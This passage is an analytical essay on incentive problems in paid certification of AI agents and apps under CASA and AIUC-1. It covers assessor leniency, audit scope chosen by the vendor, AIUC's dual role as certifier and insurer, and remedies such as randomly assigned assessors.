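Developers pay for their own assessments under both CASA and AIUC-1, as they do under EUCC. An assessor that fails too many customers may lose business to a more lenient competitor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser argues that credit ratings are the closest precedent. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

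Zeltser sees similar pressure in the SOC 2 market, where auditors compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the reports' credibility. These examples show that hiring an outside firm is not enough to make an assessment independent, although they do not show how often assessors pass unsafe software.

CASA limits the problem in several ways. The developer must meet a fixed list of requirements and does not decide how strict they are. A laboratory has a reason to protect its place on the authorised list. Google has much to lose if an approved app leaks its users' email, so it has a stronger interest in strict testing than the developer does. A laboratory can still decide how thoroughly to check an app during a short audit.

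AIUC-1 gives the agent maker more control. According to Zeltser, the maker chooses the auditor, the agent to certify and the tools to include. The maker could leave its riskiest plugins out of the assessment and still advertise the certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. If it makes the standard stricter, it may lose customers for both certificates and insurance. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assessors can create "correlated false confidence".

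Independent accreditation of assessors could help. For ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, an independent body accredits the certifiers. Schellman and Sensiba both hold that accreditation, which gives them a reputation to protect, but only AIUC accredits them for AIUC-1. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest because it assesses companies but does not advise them. That removes the temptation to approve its own advice, but its clients still decide whether to hire it again.

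Liability is currently a weaker check. AIUC states that neither a certificate nor an assessment guarantees safety or relieves a bank of responsibility for the agents it uses. Someone whose email leaks through a certified agent usually has no contract with the auditor. Legislators could let users sue assessors for careless work, but assessors would then charge more, which would hurt small plugin authors most.

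AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes a claim. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the loss AIUC carries. Suppose it earns $30,000 for certifying a doubtful agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million claim. If AIUC would pay the whole claim, its expected loss is $50,000 and it should refuse the certificate. If other insurers would pay 90%, its expected loss is only $5,000 and approval is profitable. (The figures are invented and ignore premiums.)

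The argument fails for a certified agent that has no insurance from AIUC. It is also weak for harms that rarely lead to claims, such as an email leak whose victim never learns which plugin caused it.

Insurers have one advantage over ordinary auditors: they learn from claims which failures cost money. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that the company would track where agents go wrong, and that insurers can often insist on particular precautions. If AIUC published its claims by type of failure, including those caused by third-party plugins, outsiders could judge whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

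A more direct remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their assessors. Google could assign each app to an authorised laboratory at random, and AIUC could do the same with its auditors. A second assessor could repeat a small share of the assessments, and Google and AIUC could publish how often the two assessors disagreed. Developers would still pay for their assessments, but assessors could no longer win more business by being lenient.
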